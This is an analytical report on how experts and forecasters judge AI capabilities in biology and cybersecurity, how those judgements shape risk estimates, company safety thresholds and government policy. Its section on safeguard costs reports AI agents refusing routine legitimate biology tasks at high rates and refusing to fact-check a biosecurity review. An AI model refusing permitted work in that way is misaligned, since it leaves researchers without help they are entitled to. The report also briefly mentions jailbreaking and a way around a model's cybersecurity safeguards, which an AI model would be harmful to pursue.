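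More evidence does not always correct these mistakes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing that they were not. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided forecasting software after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

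A newer experiment produced a different result. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would win 50 cents if it succeeded.

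The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance. In a separate questionnaire, failures on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI somewhat more. The experiment does not refute Dreyfuss and Raux, but it suggests that the effect is weak when people see ten results together with a summary rather than one memorable mistake.

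The bids also suggest that people adjusted too little to what they saw. A chance to win 50 cents is worth about 45 cents if you expect the tool to work nine times out of ten, and 25 cents if you expect it to work half the time. Participants who saw one failure bid 27 cents on average and those who saw five bid 21 cents, a difference of 6 cents when the tool's value had changed by about 20. The low bids may have been partly reasonable, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well.

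### Long and confident answers

People also judge a model by how its answers sound. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation. Most knew little about the topics, which included science and history.

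People who read the models' explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, they would have been more confident in the correct one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models calculated for their answers separated right from wrong much more accurately, at about 75% to 78% on the same measure. The explanations therefore left out useful information that the models had about which answers to trust.

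The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors. People were less confident when an explanation included words such as "I am not sure". When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's own probabilities, people's confidence became more accurate.

The people in this study probably looked more overconfident than ordinary users would. The researchers deliberately included many questions that were difficult for the models, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct, and someone used to a more reliable chatbot would expect more of them to be correct. This does not affect the finding about length, because participants saw long and short explanations for the same questions. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old. A virologist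 reading an answer about virology might also do much better than these participants did.

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that fluency misleads people. Most of us cannot check what an expert tells us, he says, so we rely on signs such as whether the person talks like an expert, and until recently no machine could do that. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tried to demonstrate the danger by giving customised versions of ChatGPT a set of fringe physics papers and telling them to treat the papers as authoritative. Two physicists then gave marks out of 10 to these versions' answers to 11 questions, and to answers from ordinary ChatGPT.

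The fringe versions scored between 0 and 2. Collins and colleagues saw no reason laypeople would find these versions' answers unconvincing, and the non-physicists on the team could not have spotted the errors on their own. But they did not test any lay readers, so they have argued, but not shown, that people mistake fluency for expertise.

Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on the same questions, averaging almost 8, so someone who trusted its fluent answers about established physics would usually have been right. But the team found worse mistakes when an expert wrote trickier questions. When asked to write up an invented discovery, none of the models flagged that the detector could not have made it. Fluency is a worse guide to accuracy near the edge of a field, where scientists work, than on the textbook questions that most people ask.

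The fluency argument predicts that people will overestimate AI. It would be wrong if polished wording made no difference to how much lay readers trust correct answers or how quickly they reject false ones.

Fluency also cannot explain why virologists and superforecasters underestimated how well models would do on the VCT, but it may help explain why novices in the Active Site trial often acted on bad advice from models.

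### Knowing only one of the two fields

Few people understand both AI and laboratories, so biologists may underestimate the models while AI specialists underestimate the laboratory work.

The best evidence on biologists concerns how they judge people rather than AI. Virologists expected far more novices to succeed without AI than actually did, and even the people who built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) expected virologists to score higher on it than they did. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Seth Donoughe, who until recently led SecureBio's work on AI, writes that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it would be to put their knowledge into words. Biologists who overestimate their abilities will expect AI to take longer to catch up, and those who overestimate how hard their knowledge is to express will be too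 confident that tacit knowledge will keep AI from being useful in the lab.

Donoughe gives no data for these claims, though the VCT results support the first two. SecureBio also has a stake in the subject, because it tests models for all the major AI companies and builds safeguards against misuse.

There is less evidence about AI specialists. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is a well-known example of an AI researcher misjudging other people's work, but one prediction cannot show that AI researchers in general do so. The Active Site study did not include AI developers as a separate group of forecasters, so it doesn't show whether they would have overestimated the models more than the other forecasters did.

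Two cases suggest that people who know both biology and AI can still make large errors in predicting what models can do, so ignorance of one field may not be the main problem, though two cases are not much evidence. SecureBio's biologists test AI for a living, but the VCT results still surprised them. Hong and colleagues expected about eight times as many people in the Active Site trial to succeed with models as actually did.

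### Incentives

Developers profit when customers and investors think highly of their models. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that its own experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and it published selected praise from customers. Outside testers could not check the claims about Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

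Developers' incentives do not make their claims false. Anthropic blocked most biology requests to Fable 5, which frustrated paying customers, and a company that gives up business because of a claim probably believes it. The company could still be wrong, and calling a model too dangerous for biologists could also be a way to advertise its power. Developers' results can be checked against those of independent testers. If the two usually match when both use the same model and the same test, incentives are not distorting the scores much, although developers could still publicise only the most flattering ones.

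There is little evidence that professionals underrate AI because it threatens their expertise. The idea is plausible, since a virologist who spent ten years learning to diagnose failed experiments has reason to hope that a chatbot cannot do it. But among the biologists in Bao and colleagues' study, the most cited were almost as willing as the others to adopt AI's hypotheses. Almost all the virologists SecureBio asked thought that a model as good as they were would make them more productive, which suggests that they did not feel threatened.

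Critics of AI can also have a stake in the outcome. Collins and colleagues write that the job of such critics is to produce as many demonstrations as possible of models falling short of human experts. These demonstrations can expose real weaknesses, but people who see nothing else will underestimate AI. Collins and colleagues did also publish the high marks that ordinary ChatGPT received.

Researchers could measure some of these effects by paying people for accurate forecasts. They could ask biologists and AI developers to predict a model's score on a new test, and offer a random half of each group a substantial prize for getting close. If the prize lowered the developers' forecasts and raised the biologists', people in both groups who weren't offered it were probably giving forecasts they didn't fully believe. If the prize made no difference, both groups were probably saying what they believed,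 though self-interest might still have influenced those beliefs.

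## How capability judgements enter risk estimates and safety thresholds

A wrong opinion about what AI can do has practical consequences when someone uses it to estimate the chance of an epidemic or decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The risk estimate will usually be wrong in the same direction as the opinion, so someone who underrates the models will put the risk too low. The size of the error depends on what else has to happen before a capable model leads to harm.

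### From a test score to harm

Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviewed hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far the results are from an estimate of real-world risk. A high score is a long way from such an estimate, because the risk also depends on whether the model helps a real person, whether that person completes an attempt, and whether the attempt makes many people ill.

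Even benchmark scores can be hard to interpret. Ho and Berg found that models quickly reach the top of public biology benchmarks, after which a better model can't score noticeably higher. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. They found that many questions no longer distinguished between models, and that recent progress was concentrated in the hard questions, which should, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

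Whether a model helps people depends on what they are trying to do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. But when Anthropic ran a pilot in a real lab in 2024, it saw no sign that Claude helped. Participants did surprisingly well with or without Claude, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many people think. The pilot had only eight participants and fairly basic tasks, so it is weak evidence for either conclusion. The much larger Active Site trial, which Anthropic supported, found no clear benefit on its core tasks.

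The number of attempts depends on people's intentions, which no test of a model can measure. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than it does about who might try. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases, so the report cannot be used to estimate how often people try.

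An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt to build a biological weapon once every ten years on average, 2% of attempts succeed, and half of the resulting weapons cause an epidemic. The annual risk of an epidemic is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.1%. A model that doubles the success rate raises the risk to 0.2%. If it also leads twice as many people to try, the risk is 0.4%. If companies that sell DNA then stop three-quarters of the attempts, the risk falls back to 0.1%, although the model is as capable as before.

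### What experts estimated in 2025

Few people have tried to put numbers on the whole chain. In their 2025 survey, Williams and colleagues also asked the experts and superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI had each of 13 hypothetical capabilities. The table gives the experts' median answers for two of these capabilities. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

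| Assumption | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| A model matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once every 330 years. At 1.5%, it would happen about once every 67 years, and the chance of at least one in a decade would be 14% rather than 3%.

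The last row includes two kinds of safeguards. AI companies would keep their strongest models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Experts expected these measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The estimate doesn't show how much the AI companies' measures would achieve alone.

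The order of the middle two rows is surprising. Respondents gave a higher estimate for models passing a written test than for half of non-experts being able to make a dangerous virus, although the second is much closer to an epidemic. They may have taken the test result as a sign that models would be good at many other things, including helping experts. Or the difference, a quarter of a percentage point, may be meaningless because nobody can estimate such small probabilities that precisely.

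### How a mistake about capability changes the estimate

Suppose Daniel accepts the experts' figures but has not heard how well models do on the VCT. He thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can match a top team. His estimate of the annual risk is:

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.42%

Ruth has read that o3 already did this in 2025, so she is certain of it and estimates the risk at 1.5%. Her estimate is more than three and a half times Daniel's, although they agree about terrorists, laboratories and viruses and differ only on a fact that Daniel could look up.

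This calculation simplifies by treating 0.3% as the risk if no model has the capability. The 0.3% was the experts' overall estimate, which already allowed for some chance that a model would have it. If an expert put that chance at 10%, their estimate of the risk without the capability would have to be about 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is roughly 0.3%. This expert's estimate would still rise to 1.5% if they learned that a model had the capability.

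The same arithmetic sets a limit on what the expert could consistently believe. At a 20% chance of the capability, the 1.5% risk would account for the whole 0.3% (0.2 × 1.5%), leaving no risk at all in a world without it. Anyone who gave both figures must therefore have thought it unlikely that a model would soon match the top team, which fits the late dates that most respondents gave. (The two figures are medians, so they may come from different people.)

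Ruth's 1.5% may also be too high because an expert who overestimated the top team's score was imagining a much stronger model than o3. After learning the real scores, this expert could reasonably say that the condition had been met but that the risk was lower than 1.5%.

### What happened after the wet-lab trial

Forecasters can also overestimate AI, as most of the 77 people who predicted the results of the Active Site trial did. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked all 77 about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

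Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the second figure is closer to the truth, the first was 50% too high because respondents had overestimated AI.

Even that fall in the median may not have been justified. The forecast was about 2028, but the trial tested models from mid-2025 and had only nine successes on its main measure. Some of the 30 people who did not change their estimates may have thought better models would soon make the result irrelevant, and others may have expected little from novices in the first place. The definition of "human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, and a trial of novices has little bearing on those.

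The panel did think that trials like this one were relevant to the risk. The median forecaster put the risk at 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded in a repeat of the trial with newer models, and at 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

These changes are small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. The 15 people who predicted the trial best had a median estimate of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% afterwards, but this group is too small to show that good forecasters see less risk.

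### Why the later panel started at 0.3%

The new panel's median starting estimate of 0.3% is puzzling, because the 2025 experts had said that the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if a model matched a top team on the VCT. A model then did so, and the Forecasting Research Institute publicised the result some months before it surveyed the new panel.

The two panels consisted of different people, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The 2025 figure came from experts in biology and biosecurity, whereas about 40% of the later panel were superforecasters. This difference in membership is probably not the whole explanation, because the superforecasters in the 2025 study gave answers similar to the experts'.

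The wording differed too. The 2025 question was about an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The later one also included an outbreak that caused at least $1 trillion in damage, even if it killed fewer. This broader definition should have raised the estimate, which makes the low figure harder to explain.

Some of the later forecasters may not have known that a model had matched the team. Others may have known but concluded that the test was less informative than it had seemed. The two panels gave nearly the same risk when they assumed that half of novices could do the laboratory work (1.25% and 1.3%), although the two questions described different tasks. This suggests that they roughly agreed on how much risk would follow if novices gained real skills, and that any disagreement was about whether a high test score means novices will gain those skills.

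Another possibility is that people give dramatic answers to hypothetical questions but do not revise their beliefs when the hypothetical comes true. The institute could test this by telling the original 46 experts that the condition has been met and asking them to estimate the risk again. If most still say 0.3%, policymakers should put little weight on the 1.5% estimate.

### The "cannot rule out" argument

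AI companies face a similar problem when they decide how to release a model. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards must apply. The developer has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, but the evidence may leave it 30% or 60% sure. It therefore needs a rule for what to do when it is uncertain.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for stronger ones. Uncertainty about a model's capabilities was therefore a reason to add protection, even without proof that the model was dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it added stronger biological safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with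 basic scientific training develop weapons.

OpenAI also strengthened its biological safeguards in 2025 without proof that a model had crossed its threshold. The company wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the level at which its policy required those safeguards.

The argument behind these decisions has four premises:

1. A model that significantly helps people with basic training make biological weapons could contribute to a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
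2. The available tests do not show that the new model lacks this capability.
3. Better tests would take too long to settle the matter before release.
4. The safeguards would cost less than the harm they can be expected to prevent.

If all four are true, the developer should add the safeguards now, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

There is good evidence for the second and third premises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, because the tests are too easy. A laboratory trial would be more convincing, but the company has a more powerful model by the time one is finished.

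The second premise is also a very weak claim, because it describes the tests rather than the model. A developer with bad tests cannot rule out much, even for a mediocre model. "We cannot rule it out" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, which might call for different safeguards.

The developer may not have made clear what it is trying to rule out. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's biology threshold for leaving open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. Two people could therefore agree exactly on what a model enables novices to do and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

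The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which compares two costs. Safeguards are worth having if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model has the capability, H is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is what they cost. In the 2025 survey, safeguards cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points in the case where half of non-experts could make influenza virus. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that amounts to 850 expected deaths a year. At a 10% chance that the capability exists, it is 85. The true benefit could be much larger, since an epidemic could kill millions. It could also be smaller for any one company, because the 850 assumes that the whole industry acts and that governments require DNA screening.

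The comparison must also account for timing. A company that adds safeguards too early can loosen them, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 two months after its release. If it acts too late, somebody may already have used the model to do harm, and a developer can't take back copies of a model that it has let people download. This is a good reason to start with strict safeguards, provided the company loosens them when the evidence allows.

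A later case in cybersecurity shows that such suspicions can prove correct. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest level in its policy. It paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security rules, and compared the decision to its precautions in biology the year before. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. Biology has had no equally clear confirmation, because it is much easier to check whether a model can find software flaws than whether it can help a novice in a lab.

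### What safeguards cost researchers

Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its safeguards at a reasonable cost to the company. But much of the burden falls on biologists, whose legitimate questions can look like dangerous ones.

In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

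Many of the combinations refused legitimate work about as often as the concealed hazards, or more often. On tasks like these, such a system inconveniences researchers without singling out the dangerous requests. The hazards were deliberately disguised, so the results do not show how well the same systems would handle an obvious request for a weapon.

In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who worked on the benchmark, describes using frontier AI in May 2026 as a daily experience of "frustration". Refusals also affect people who work on preventing biological attacks. Turner tried to have a group of AI agents fact-check the review of biosecurity benchmarks, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner checked the paper by hand.

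Better-designed safeguards could block fewer legitimate questions. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the models that were best at refusing dangerous questions also refused more of the legitimate ones. But most of the legitimate questions they refused were close to dangerous subjects, so SecureBio thinks developers could reduce these refusals by defining the boundary between dangerous and legitimate questions more precisely.

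Special access for approved researchers also reduces the burden, but only for people who know about it and qualify. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes one such programme, which the company announced in May 2026 for trusted developers of pandemic defences.

No one seems to have estimated how much research these refusals prevent or delay, so C in the inequality is as uncertain as p. A refusal that delays a student by ten minutes hardly matters compared with a small chance of an epidemic, but refusals that delayed an important vaccine by a month could cause more deaths than the safeguards prevent.

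The benefit also depends on whether the safeguards are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not covered about 50,000 contractors for 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The models' capabilities were the same in both assessments, and only the company's knowledge of its safeguards had changed.

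### The thresholds in late 2026

Both companies now have two levels for biological and chemical weapons. The first level in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) describes the company's most powerful models as having this ability. In 2025 the company could not rule this out, and it now assumes it is true, though there is still no laboratory trial that shows it.

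The second level concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this level if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit from the few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic would then extend its safeguards to more uses of its models and warn policymakers about the most worrying ways people could misuse them.

OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical one could create unprecedented ways. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using it when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

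Anthropic's policy has become less binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it promises to delay a model only in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace of AI development. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

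Ambiguous test results were one reason for the rewrite. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

In May 2026 Anthropic also narrowed the wording of its higher threshold, from models that could "significantly help" well-resourced groups to develop new weapons to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August the company reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new definition. They might well have met the old one.

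The new wording may describe the danger better, since a team that still needs a world-class specialist has not overcome its main obstacle. But the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the wording ignores other ways a model could help. He also expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so when a decision about a model is pending. If a company can change a threshold at that point, the threshold gives outsiders little assurance about what the company will do.

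Deciding whether a model has crossed the higher threshold still depends on the judgement of a few people. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, and outside reviewers agreed in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. But they noted that the decision rested largely on subjective assessments by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical capabilities. The reviewers also estimated that in one RNA sequence design task, the people Anthropic compared with the model had 2 to 10 times its resources, so the model might have done better with a larger computing budget.

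## How governments have acted on judgements about AI capabilities

Officials who have the wrong idea of what AI can do may still choose the right policies. To show that a misjudgement led to the wrong policy in a particular case, someone has to establish that officials relied on certain people's judgement of AI's capabilities, that the judgement was wrong, and that officials would have acted differently if it had been right.

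Most policies that seem to rest on a mistake about AI could also be explained by values, lobbying or institutional delay. Suppose a minister's advisers wrongly say that chatbots are useless to biologists, and the minister then rejects a bill requiring safety tests for AI. The minister may dislike all new rules for business, may have listened to AI companies that opposed the bill, or may run a department that takes two years to draft any policy. In any of these cases, better advice would have led to the same result.

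| Case | Did officials rely on the judgement? | Was it wrong? | Would a better one have changed policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US advice on AI-designed viruses, 2025 | Little sign of it | Overtaken for viruses that infect bacteria | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | To some extent | Right about exploiting software flaws, unproven about finding them | Probably not |
| US order against two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Possibly |
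| UK AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | Probably | Partly overstated | Probably not |
| US rules on research and DNA orders, 2026 | In part | Mostly right | Probably not |
| Attack on lattice cryptography, November 2026 | Yes | Apparently not | Acting on the rumours could have done harm |

### Advice on AI-designed viruses

In March 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a committee's assessment of how AI could change biological risks. It is mainly about specialised biological design tools rather than chatbots. The committee found that these tools could already design toxins, though the threat would probably be local. The tools might also predict a few features related to how harmful an existing pathogen is. But no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could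 train one to do so.

Six months later, researchers at Stanford University reported training models on the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. The models produced new viral genomes, which the researchers built and tested on a harmless strain of bacteria. Feldman's Washington Post opinion piece, *AI just created a working virus. The U.S. isn’t prepared for that*, presented this as a danger the country was not ready for. By October 2026, a Californian lab had claimed to have treated a patient with an AI-designed virus that attacks drug-resistant bacteria, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

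Bacteriophages are viruses, so the committee's sentence was false by the end of 2025. The statement about data also proved too broad, since phage DNA was enough to train the Stanford models.

But the comparison is not a fair test of the committee's judgement. The committee examined virus design because of concern about threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. To design such a virus, a model would have to predict how it spreads between people and makes them ill, which the committee thought AI did badly. The phage result does not show that AI can do this. Researchers can also safely test many phages on a dish of bacteria, but they cannot test designs for a human virus on people.

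The committee had also expected its findings to go out of date. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government would watch for certain developments and reassess the risk when one occurred. One trigger was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can copy itself. The phage work arguably met this condition, depending on how often a design has to succeed to count as predictable. An official who followed the advice would therefore have reassessed the risk in September 2025.

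There is little sign that officials relied on the report. The committee answered questions raised by an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the report came out. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, does not mention the report. The case shows how quickly expert advice can go out of date, but it is a poor example of a mistake distorting policy.

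### Testing Anthropic's claims about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in software used around the world. Outsiders had good reason to check this claim, because Anthropic was judging its own product and the announcement made the model sound extraordinarily powerful.

The UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its results six days after the model's announcement, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, with continued improvement on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system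 to find hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in code from exploiting it, which means writing an attack that uses the flaw. Epoch found a large and real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, although sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and had not caused a catastrophe.

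It was unclear whether the new model was much better than the old one at finding flaws. The organisations with access reported many more flaws than before, but they had also spent much more money looking for them. A company that pays for ten times as many searches might find five times as many flaws even with the old model. To find out whether the new model is better, someone would have to give both models the same code and budget.

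The announcement did influence people outside the company. German banks consulted the authorities and security experts, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action, citing advances in both finding and exploiting flaws. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, made a video about Mythos within days of the announcement. In a later reply to his critics, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50.

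The doubts about finding flaws probably would not have changed the main decision, even if they are justified. A model that can turn known flaws into working attacks is dangerous even if it finds no new ones, because many organisations take weeks or months to install fixes. The doubts matter more for planning, because a government needs many more people to fix flaws if it expects AI to uncover ten times as many, but needs organisations to install fixes sooner if it expects faster attacks on known flaws.

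Two months later, on 12 June, the US government went further than Anthropic had and ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

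The government soon reversed the order, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had spent two weeks analysing the model with Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. This case best fits the claim that a misjudgement distorted policy, since officials clearly acted on a belief about what people could do with a model and changed course after examining it. But the officials might have been right in June and satisfied by later changes to the safeguards. Investors were also warning that the freeze helped Chinese competitors, and that pressure could have ended it whatever the analysis found. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct without seeing the evidence the officials had.

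### The charge of regulatory capture

Governments get much of their information about frontier models from the companies that sell them. Critics argue that the companies use this position to obtain rules that suit them. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

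In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for AI legislation. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the government could block training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Amodei also wants a limit on how fast companies can use AI to build better AI.

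David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and used to be the White House's "AI czar", called the plan regulatory capture, Axios reported. He had explained his reasons more fully in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, saying they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting an approval process to replace liability for harm their products caused. He also denied that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

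Other critics argue that compulsory audits could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition, because a large company can easily afford an audit that would ruin a small one. Sacks also expects delays. In August he compared a related proposal to a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that China would win while US companies waited for their models to be tested (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) has the full quotation).

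Anthropic replied most fully in October 2025, when Sacks made the same charge over its support for a Californian law on AI transparency. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing". He argued that simple rules with thresholds that exempt start-ups could help the whole industry, and compared them to labels on food and medicine, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had supported the state law only because Congress had not produced one. Amodei's November post also partly answers the challenge to "go ahead", since he writes that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

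Clark's answer on cost works for start-ups that are exempt from an audit, because they do not have to pay for one. It does not help a company such as Meta, which is large enough to be covered but behind the leaders. It also does not address the objection about METR. If the same donors support both a company and the people who inspect it, outsiders may reasonably want a different inspector.

The charge is about motives, but a company can profit from a true warning, so the warning has to be checked against evidence of the danger. Sacks acknowledged in September that he does not see what the companies see in their labs. Better access for independent testers would help settle whether the danger is real, even if Amodei's motives were entirely commercial.

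The three premises also apply to Sacks's own judgement. In May 2025, as a White House official, he said that Anthropic tended to present legitimate concerns in the most sensational way, and gave its warnings about biological weapons as an example. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most virologists on the VCT, which made the warnings more credible than he suggested, but the later wet-lab trial found that AI gave novices no clear benefit on the core tasks. His judgement was therefore neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A more accurate judgement might not have changed his advice, since his main objections concern competition, delay and China.

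### How cryptographers assessed a new attack

The best recent example of officials getting a quick, reliable judgement comes from cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use such problems because they are supposed to be too hard even for quantum computers. One paper described a new quantum attack on them.

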